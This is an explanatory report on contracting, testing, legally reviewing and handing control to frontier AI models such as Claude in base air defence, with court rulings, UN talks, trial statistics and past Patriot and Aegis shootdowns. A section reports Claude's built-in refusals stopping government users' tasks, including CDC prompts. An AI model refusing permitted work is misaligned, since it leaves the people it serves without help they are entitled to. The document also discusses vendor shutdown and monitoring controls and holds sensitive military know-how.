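"Stop" here means withdrawing legal permission. The district court found that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were "a purely contractual limit" and that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. If an officer used Claude against the terms during an attack, the software would keep running, and Anthropic could complain or sue afterwards. If the base reached the model through the company's own servers, however, the company could cut off access within seconds, so a base that intends to rely on a model in an emergency should hold its own copy.

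Requiring a call to the vendor combines the worst features of the other designs, because it takes time the crew doesn't have and forces an officer who can't get through to either break the contract or hold fire. Its one advantage is that the vendor can warn against a use it knows to be unsafe, but a written warning before deployment would serve the same purpose.

With a written list, a crew knows exactly what it may do, but the list is slow to change. The Pentagon and Anthropic spent three months on this list and never finished it. Michael emailed Amodei on March 4 that they were "very close", a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Listing functions rather than scenarios would leave fewer gaps, provided the list makes clear whether "interception" includes crewed aircraft.

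A general defensive clause lets the commander act first. The military then has a set number of days to tell the vendor which version of the model it used, for what function, and whether the model made mistakes. Without this notice, a vendor that cannot see how the military uses its product would never learn of a failure. Secrecy is a manageable obstacle because vendor employees with security clearances could read the report. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

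Like an exception in a statute, this clause should cover only weapons already on their way. Otherwise, commanders could describe a strike on a launcher as defensive. The clause should also specify what the vendor may do if it objects. For example, the vendor could refuse to supply the next version while the military keeps the current one for six months. That would give the base time to replace the software without requiring the vendor to indefinitely support a use it opposes.

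An "all lawful uses" term is the simplest for a commander, who needs to check only the government's rules. But Dorsey and colleagues ask who interprets the law when a company and a military disagree, given that few legal rules deal specifically with military AI. The term also exposes the vendor to policy changes. The Pentagon can rewrite its own autonomy directive, so a use that the directive forbids today could be allowed next year without any change to the contract.

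Michael argues that the Pentagon's safety tests make a vendor's limits unnecessary, but this wording gives the vendor no clear right to insist on those tests. A vendor could ask for "all lawful uses that meet the testing rules in force on the date of signature". The Pentagon could still choose its operations, and the company would know what testing was required before anyone connected its model to a weapon.

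The general defensive clause fits missile defence best. It doesn't require a call to the vendor or a complete list of scenarios, and it gives the vendor some way to learn from mistakes. "All lawful uses" would work equally well during an attack, but the vendor would lose its say over many uses that have nothing to do with urgency.

### When the model refuses

A model may refuse a task even when the contract permits it. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can intervene, but the monitoring on Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. A refusal on a Pentagon system would therefore most likely come from the model's training, and an officer could not remove it by citing the contract.

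Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the federal appeals court in Washington found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. In one case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to solve the problem, and the district court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

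That kind of repair does not help an officer who has 100 seconds. According to the district court, engineers cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use.

The contract should therefore list the functions that the delivered version must perform, and let the military reject a version that declines to perform them in trials using realistic attack data. Engineers should also program the battery to treat a missing or late answer from the AI as a failure and return to its ordinary fire-control software. Neither measure requires the company's help during an attack.

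Some refusals, however, deserve the operator's attention because they give information about a particular target. If Claude declines to mark one track as hostile because it looks like an airliner, the system should send that track to the operator and continue with the others, rather than let the fallback software fire at it. A refusal to work on weapons at all gives the operator no such information.

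### What other companies accepted

Officials told the Inquirer that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed an agreement for classified systems. The companies did not answer the newspaper's questions. Michael said on the podcast in March that all three had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, though some still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work.

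OpenAI's agreement may have included more than that phrase. According to a news report that the district court described, Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that a "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on was "safety theater". A layer that can block answers could stop a defence system during an attack, even under a contract that permits every lawful use, while one that only records what users ask would not. A military buyer should find out whether the layer can block answers before putting the model in an air-defence battery.

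Competition also makes a vendor's refusal matter less. At a February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would hold a veto. When several models can do a job and one company refuses, the military loses some quality and has to take time to test a replacement. A refusal matters much more after engineers have built one company's model into a battery, so the military should compare terms before choosing a model.

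### The supply-chain label and the courts

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". When the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes.

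Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told the Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract. The district court noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On August 27, it ruled that the government had instead violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. It also struck down the designation, which had been made under a law aimed at sabotage.

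The Pentagon had also acted under a separate 2018 supply-chain law, and the appeals court in Washington upheld that action on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk. Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon's label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that it was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

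The two courts applied different laws, but both of their main observations matter to a contract drafter. As the district court found, a company may be unable to switch off a model once it is deployed. The model may still decline certain tasks as delivered, as the appeals court noted. A clause against remote shutdown covers only interference after delivery, not refusals already built into the model.

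The government also made temporary exceptions for its own use of Claude, although Michael had told Anthropic that exceptions did not work. Trump's order gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase Claude out, and a Pentagon memo allowed 180 days to remove it. SecurityWeek reported that the classified systems containing Claude included some used in the Iran war. An immediate ban would presumably have disrupted operations that depended on it.

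### No vendor with an off switch

The White House turned the Pentagon's main complaint into policy in June 2026 with a memorandum, NSPM-11. It orders national security agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises the rule more loosely, as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

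A contract that required the military to call the vendor during an attack would almost certainly break this rule, because the vendor could prevent the use by refusing. A written list of permitted uses is harder to classify. It gives the vendor no power over listed uses, but an official could argue that leaving a use off the list prevents it. The defensive clause should comply if the vendor's objections affect only future versions and the military may keep the version it has.

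The memorandum does not mention refusals by the model itself. An agency could treat a trained refusal as a way of preventing use, and the vendor could reply that the agency had tested and accepted the model. A list of promised functions would settle that argument before deployment.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency may set up a waiver process for companies it still needs. Each waiver can last up to one year, and acceptable reasons include "operational imperatives", testing and other mission-critical work. The agency must reduce the risks and supervise the use more closely. Its head must report the waiver in writing to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress or specify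 whether an agency may renew a waiver.

According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, when Trump signed the memorandum, and the waiver provision could cover that use.

A waiver of this kind allows an agency to keep dealing with a company. It does not permit uses that the company's terms forbid, and the Pentagon's rules on testing and human judgment still apply. The memorandum does not mention the 2018 supply-chain law, so a unit that wanted Claude for base defence would have to ask its lawyers whether a waiver overrode the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under that law. Even if it did, the unit would need a tested replacement ready before the year ended.

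## What must be tested and legally reviewed before first use

Even with a signed exception and the vendor's permission, a commander needs some reason to believe that the system will shoot at the right targets. Tests and a legal review normally provide that reason, but both take time. Medicine is a useful starting point for judging how much of this work can wait, because it has a well-known procedure for using products before the usual checks are finished.

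### The medical precedent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue an emergency use authorization for a drug, vaccine or test it has not approved. The health secretary must first declare that an actual emergency, or a significant potential for one, justifies such authorizations. The Secretary of Defense can make the underlying finding when the danger is to American forces. Slotkin's waiver for autonomous weapons does not specify whether a potential emergency is enough.

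The FDA then applies four tests to each product:

1. The disease or other threat is serious or life-threatening.
2. On all the scientific evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

The second test lowers the standard of evidence. Ordinary approval requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which usually means controlled trials. In an emergency, laboratory work and early results in patients may be enough, but the maker must still have some data.

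An authorization also comes with conditions. Health workers and patients must be told the product's known risks, that it is unapproved and that patients may refuse it. The FDA can limit who receives the product and require reports of harm. It can revoke the authorization when the product no longer meets the tests.

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for Covid-19, based on laboratory studies and reports on small groups of patients. The authorisation covered only hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kg and could not join a clinical trial. The FDA revoked it on June 15. By then the British RECOVERY trial had compared 1,542 patients on the drug with 3,132 who received only the usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7% of those on the drug and 23.5% of the others had died. The drug can also disturb the heart's rhythm, and the FDA concluded that its benefits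 no longer outweighed its risks.

A doctor treating one patient at a time could not have discovered this, because about a quarter of patients died either way. Similarly, a commander who used an untested model in one raid, and whose base survived, could not tell whether the model had helped or harmed the defence.

An untested frontier model at the base facing 200 drones would pass the first of the four tests and probably no others. Nobody has evidence that it may be effective at this work, nobody can weigh its risks without knowing its error rate, and the base already has tested software and an operator who can approve fire at whole formations. If the tested software broke down, the model might pass the fourth test, but it would still fail the second. The case for using a model would be much stronger, at least for a narrow use, if it had done well in a few dozen realistic trials.

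The comparison with medicine fails in two ways, and both are reasons to ask for more evidence before using a weapon. Patients can normally refuse a drug, and the drug is meant to protect the person who bears the risk. The president can waive the right to refuse for members of the armed forces, but the drug is still meant to protect them. Passengers on an airliner passing the base haven't agreed to the risk and don't benefit from the base's defence. Residents of a nearby town are a less clear case, because the defence may also protect them from a drone that would otherwise land on them.

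The other difference is that an enemy, unlike a virus, adapts on purpose. An enemy who discovers that a model classifies slow drones as decoys will put explosives on slow drones, so evidence from before the first raid may be much less useful by the third.

A base has 100 seconds to decide, while the FDA has days or weeks. This is a reason to decide early, although supporters of using a model first could cite the same difference in their favour. Drug makers can send the FDA their data before an emergency starts, and a weapon's developers can also have their test results ready.

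### Why the lawyers come first

In a weapons legal review, lawyers examine whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a review from every state that has joined the protocol. The state must determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". It must do this while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon, before using it in an attack.

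The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It has still reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s, and the services must conduct this review even when the Pentagon grants a waiver for urgent military need. American reviewers ask whether any rule specifically bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning nobody can direct it at a particular military target.

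For an interceptor aimed at drones, the first two questions are usually easy. If software picks the targets, the answer to the third depends on that software. A lawyer cannot answer it by reading a frontier model's code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. The lawyer needs test results showing how often the system mistakes a civilian aircraft for a drone and under what conditions. At least some of the testing therefore has to come before the legal review, and a commander who skips the tests makes a proper review impossible.

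A reviewer can also approve a weapon with limits on its use. The review may conclude that a battery is lawful over open sea but not under a civilian air route, or that the crew must turn off automatic fire when a particular sensor fails. The crew needs those limits during an attack, so a review completed a month later would be too late to protect the passengers of an airliner put in danger.

A new version of the model can invalidate an earlier review. The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for a new check whenever a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. An update to a frontier model could have that effect even if the vendor meant only to improve the model's answers to office workers, because training changes the same parameters that produce all of its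 behaviour.

### An airliner near the missile's path

Shooting down an incoming missile counts as an attack in the law of armed conflict, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as violence against an enemy "whether in offence or in defence". Three rules then apply. Distinction means the defender may aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the defender to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians.

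Software defending a base against a cruise missile could realistically mistake an airliner crossing near the missile's path for a second missile, fire at it and hit a civilian object. In December 2024, Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones near Grozny when an Azerbaijan Airlines jet arrived to land. The jet was damaged and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. Vladimir Putin later acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded close to it.

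The software could also identify both objects correctly and still fire an interceptor that homes in on the larger one. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is ten civilian lives, which a commander might find excessive if the missile threatens an empty hangar but not if it threatens a full barracks. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is a fifth of one life, and firing is much easier to justify. The law has no formula for this decision, and commanders need at least a rough idea of the error rate to judge it.

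Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. An officer with ten minutes can call air traffic control, but one with 18 seconds can do little more than check whether the aircraft is broadcasting an identification signal, which software can do faster. The law therefore already allows for urgency, and it contains no separate emergency exception to these rules. It also requires precautions from those who plan an attack, so the base's planners have to consider beforehand whether they could close the airspace or draw the firing zone to avoid the air route.

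Falling debris is a problem even when the system makes no mistakes. Suppose the 200 drones cross a town one kilometre wide on their way to the base. At 40 metres per second, a drone spends 25 seconds above it. If the battery holds fire during that time, nothing it shoots falls on the town, but ten lasers that each need five seconds per drone could have destroyed 50 drones. The battery could make up some of those missed shots by firing earlier, while the drones are over the fields beyond the town, if its sensors reach that far.

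A model can estimate where the wreckage will land, but the commander should decide how many injuries in the town are acceptable in exchange for destroying 50 more drones, because that is a judgment a commander is legally expected to make. The commander can make it in advance, perhaps by allowing fire over the town only at drones heading for occupied buildings, and testers can then check that the software follows the instruction. Lawyers disagree about whether the proportionality rule protects a state's own civilians, but a reviewer at a home base should count them anyway because the government has other duties to protect them.

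### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons but would still allow some use of them in missile defence. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the others to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus that soldiers borrow for a day is a military target only because of its use, and may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon strikes it. The risk of such a mistake is much lower with a missile.

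This rule fits an attack by cruise missiles or purpose-built attack drones, but it is harder to apply to a hobby drone, which is a civilian product. If somebody straps a grenade to one, a lawyer could argue either that it has become a weapon or that it is a military target only because of its present use. If the second argument is right, the ICRC's rule would forbid automatic fire at one of the most common threats to a base. Any such rule should explicitly cover armed drones of every origin and require tests of whether the system can tell an armed drone from a photographer's drone.

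The ICRC also insisted on keeping the testing provisions in the UN group's July 2026 draft. These called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for target selection that is adequately predictable and reliable. The December draft placed legal reviews and tests "prior to potential deployment" and had no clause for emergencies.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Defensive systems received no general exemption, so the definition covers a base-defence battery that can select and engage targets by itself, even if its makers built it only to stop missiles.

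The chair's statement does help a crew that approves fire at whole formations. Under it, as under the Pentagon's directive, a particular formation that people have selected counts as a "specific group of targets", but a class of objects from which the system chooses does not.

Turkey came closest to describing a pre-authorised defence. Its delegate said for the record that Turkey reads the text as not ruling out autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". No other delegation asked to speak about this at that meeting, but silence late in a long negotiation is weak evidence of agreement. Turkey, which like the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

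Few of the governments and groups that want a treaty were satisfied with the report. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and fundamental changes made at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. In March, the United States had objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

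The November conference in Geneva gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument, but did not open negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the early hours of the last day, and that both were gone by 3:30. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

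For at least the next two years, the UN talks are unlikely to produce new bans or permissions for bases. The existing law of armed conflict still applies, as does Article 36 for states that have joined the protocol. A drafter who wants an exception to remain lawful under a future treaty could use the September report's distinction between a formation and a class of targets, since even the most reluctant states accepted the report.

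### How many clean trials are enough

A system that makes no mistakes in a series of independent trials could still have an error rate above zero. For example, a system that errs once in a hundred attempts will often get through 20 without a mistake. Statisticians therefore calculate how high the error rate could be before a run without mistakes would be surprising.

If the error rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, n trials in a row would be error-free less than one time in twenty.

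| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but a cautious commander has to plan for the bound because the evidence does not exclude it. In the airliner example, the upper bound on expected loss is ten lives after 60 trials without an error, and a fifth of one life after 3,000. A single error raises the bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so a system that failed once in 60 trials could have an error rate of almost 8%.

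A raid by 200 drones is closer to one trial of the system than to 200, because all the drones arrive in the same weather, in front of the same radar, and probably from the same factory. If fog obscures the cameras' view or the enemy has found a shape that the model misreads, the system may get most of the 200 wrong at once. It may get all of them right in good conditions, but that would be little evidence of how it performs in fog.

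By a formula used in survey statistics, a raid of m drones gives about as much evidence as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent trials, where r is the correlation between the system's errors on those drones. A raid of 200 drones is equivalent to fewer than ten trials if r is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, and to about two if r is 0.5. A vendor who reports 3,000 correct decisions from 15 mock raids may have shown only that fewer than about 18% of raids go wrong.

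A trial also tests only the dangers it includes. If testers fly a civilian aircraft through the area in six of 60 mock raids, only those six test whether the battery spares civilian aircraft. Even if it spares the aircraft all six times, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 39%. Testers with little time should therefore include the worst danger in every trial, even though this makes the exercises less typical.

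The calculation assumes that future raids will resemble the tested ones, so no number of past trials covers an enemy who changes tactics. A separate team that knows how the system works should run some of the trials and try to fool it. The team's successes are more useful than another hundred clean runs of the usual scenario, because each one identifies something to fix or a condition under which the crew should turn off automatic fire.

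The right number of trials depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Over closed desert airspace, where the likely mistake is wasting an interceptor, 60 test raids without an error may be enough. Under a busy air route, even 3,000 might be too few, and it would be better to keep automatic fire away from the route.

### Simulation and silent running

A base that stages six mock raids a day would need 500 days to stage 3,000, so testers will want to run most trials on a computer. A simulator can run thousands of raids overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as one in which an airliner flies through live fire.

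But a clean record in a simulator puts a bound on the error rate only in the simulator. If its programmers have misjudged how a decoy looks on radar, all 3,000 raids contain the same mistake. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, sorted the cars' 2023 crashes in California. In half of them, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that was not there, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In a third of them, the car had responded badly to another road user's unexpected behaviour. Developers had not anticipated either problem and discovered both only on real streets.

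Air defence systems could fail in much the same ways as self-driving cars. A battery could fire at a radar echo that isn't an aircraft, or encounter a friendly pilot with a damaged engine turning towards the base from an unusual direction. Cummings concludes that countries need physical test ranges, and that no AI system trained on data can mature through simulation alone. The comparison with cars may overstate the difficulty, since a city street is more varied than the sky over a base. It may also understate it, because an air-defence system faces enemies who are trying to make it fail.

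Testers can combine the two methods by staging a few dozen live raids and running the same raids in the simulator. If the model behaves differently in the two settings, testers need to correct the simulator before anyone relies on its thousands of results.

A third method, which the autonomy directive already allows, is to run the model silently on the base's real sensors while the existing software controls the weapons. Engineers then compare the model's choices with what the objects turned out to be, and can start with the cases where those choices differ from the existing software's. A base under an air route with 300 flights a day would collect 3,000 civilian tracks in ten days. Because the same airlines fly the same routes every day, these tracks provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would, but they do test whether the model mistakes civilian aircraft for threats, which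 is the error that matters most at such a base.

Silent running gives much better evidence about false alarms than about missed drones, because real attacks are rare. The model's choices also have no effect during silent running, so it cannot show what happens after the first shot, when wreckage fills the radar picture and the surviving drones scatter. Live firing against target drones has to cover that.

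There appears to be no public test of a frontier model assigning real weapons to real targets, so any claim about its reliability in this role must be based on indirect evidence. Some of the evidence critics use is old. Cummings cites a result in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored at best 53% in tests of spatial reasoning, and she considers generative AI unable to do mathematics reliably. Later models are far better at both, so a 2023 score is not a good reason to reject a 2026 model.

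Her point about unpredictability has held up better. A frontier model may give different answers to the same question, and even after engineers remove most of that randomness, its answer can change when someone rewords the input or adds one more radar track. High average scores also don't show how serious the errors are. A model that is right 99% of the time would misjudge two of 200 objects on average, which is an excellent result if it misses two decoys but a disaster if it fires at two helicopters. In early 2026, Amodei doubted the reliability of the models available then, so a base considering a newer model would have to test that version.

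Testers should therefore repeat each recorded raid many times, change small details such as the order of the tracks, and count how often the model's answer about a target changes. They should measure its slowest response times as well as its average, because the battery goes back to its ordinary software whenever an answer is late. Repeating one raid 100 times shows whether the model is consistent, but the repeats count as only one raid in the 3/n calculation.

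### What the Pentagon shortened in 2026

The Pentagon has already tried to speed up these checks for counter-drone weapons. Hegseth's order, dated September 28 and released on October 2, set deadlines. Vincent reports that it also made Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, a central store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all safety reviews of such weapons.

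| Check | What the order changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon safety review | Reviewers share hazard data through the task force | A review of each weapon |
| Legal review | Lawyers should generally finish in ten days | The review, with a copy to the Pentagon's General Counsel |
| Authority to operate on military networks | Officials are to cut months to days or weeks | Testing and validation first |
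| Use of radio frequencies | The chief information officer had 30 days to review the process and suggest ways to speed it up | Approval of the frequencies |
| Autonomy directive | Nothing | Tests, operator training and design for human judgment |

Bases can save time with little loss of safety by sharing data on hazards that are the same everywhere. If one base has measured how far an interceptor's debris scatters, others do not need to repeat the work. But how often the software confuses a drone with a light aircraft depends on local air traffic and weather, so a base beside an airport should not rely on results from tests in the desert.

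The corrected version of November 5 kept the legal review but changed who handles it. According to Vincent, lawyers now send completed reviews to the General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The earlier version gave this role to a deputy general counsel and said the same deputy would help coordinate a fielding review, a line the new version removes. Nobody has explained the change publicly, and it may be only an administrative correction. But the adviser works for a task force whose purpose includes removing delays, so it matters that the General Counsel's staff read the reviews and don't merely file them.

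Officials who must record each delay as a "risk of inaction" should also have to record the risk of acting. For example, they could write on each interim approval the number of independent trials and the resulting upper bound on the failure rate. A commander who received a battery with "12 clean raids, none near civilian aircraft" on its papers would know that it had been tested in only 12 raids and never near civilian aircraft.

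Faster approval works best for jammers, guns and interceptors whose behaviour engineers already understand. It suits AI models less well, partly because the Pentagon's purchasing rules are vague about what to check. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) follows an imaginary AI project and an ordinary software project through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. It found general support for testing and cybersecurity, but weak or missing instructions on training data, on tracing a model's behaviour to its sources, and on when a change in performance should lead to retraining. Much of the AI-specific advice was in supplementary documents, which each office interprets for itself. An official could therefore certify a model as "tested, validated" without a common standard for either word.

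An interim approval can still postpone much of the testing if it permits use only under conditions already tested. The FDA did something similar when it limited hydroxychloroquine to certain hospital patients, although its evidence was much weaker than it needed to be. Suppose a model has passed 60 varied mock raids in dry weather, against uncrewed drones and with the airspace closed, and lawyers have reviewed that use. Officials could approve one version of the model for those conditions and test it in rain, near air routes and against new types of drone over the following year. If an attack came in the rain, the crew would use the older software. Even for this narrow use, tests must first show that the operator can stop the battery, that the weapons stay inside their zone, and that the fallback software takes over when the model fails.

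## Handing control to the system during an attack and taking it back

A crew with a tested and approved system still has to switch it to automatic at the right moment, watch what it does and switch it back. Crews of several air-defence systems have done this for decades. Their accidents show where the handover tends to go wrong, and in most of those accidents a person decided to fire.

### Automatic modes already in service

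The US Army's Patriot battery, which fires at aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that crews use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The operator's screen shows a symbol for each tracked object and the computer's classification of it. The operator can halt an engagement before launch or abort the interceptor in flight. The crew can also keep the launchers on standby, which prevents firing in either mode.

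Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's choices. Patriot's engineers had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army became less cautious after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles.

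Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives the crew finer control. The crew writes rules, known as doctrine, that set how the system reacts to a track with a given speed, height or direction. Operators enter this doctrine by hand to select the automated reactions, according to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' manuals. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a setting in which Aegis fires at anything that fits the rules unless somebody intervenes. The book also describes a keyed switch that blocks all firing. Officers can also stop an engagement by ordering "break engage", "hold fire" or "cease fire".

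Some other American ships use a simpler arrangement. The Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes a self-defence system that either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the missile and launches decoys by itself.

Once an operator has switched the Phalanx gun to automatic, it fires at objects approaching fast enough on a course that could hit the ship. It doesn't check whether they are friendly, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft away or hold fire. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys launched by the battleship Missouri and hit the Missouri. The gun can fire for only about 20 seconds before its magazine is empty.

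The US Army has used a land version to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds explode in the air so fewer land on the people below. The crew has typically kept a person in the firing chain, mainly to hold fire when friendly aircraft are near.

Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each incoming rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. Its operators see the rockets' tracks and predicted impact points. Published descriptions differ on whether an operator must approve each interceptor launch or only has a chance to veto it.

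### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land.

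The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The battery could not send a second type of query because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

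The crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation gives ten seconds for this engagement. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. American investigators also found that the crew had followed the rules. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they blamed the identification failure and found no negligence, while the British board also criticised the missile criteria, the training and the planning of flight routes.

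Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, so that people could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile where the computer had predicted one, and the interceptor instead locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

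The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to wait for permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected. A commander who takes control back after an accident needs a middle setting, such as approval for each formation, or the base may lose its defence.

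An air-defence system can be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires, because friendly aircraft can far outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each engagement. American Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake. That is about one error per 20,000 sorties, but it is two of the 11 engagements by American Patriots, or 18%.

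The same arithmetic makes a clean test record less reassuring. As the calculation for test raids showed, a system that makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials could still have an error rate of 0.1%. At that rate, there would have been 41 shootdowns if each of those sorties had met one battery once.

### Shootdowns that a person ordered

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Investigators faulted an officer for not adequately checking the information he passed to Captain Will Rogers, who decided to fire.

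The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the official investigation found the Iranian Airbus was climbing at 10,000 feet inside its normal air corridor. The Pentagon had first said it was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside the corridor. Aegis had recorded the climb correctly, but people in the ship's control room reported a descent. The display made this mistake easier, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* describes plans to change how the system showed approaching targets and to give its operators psychological tests.

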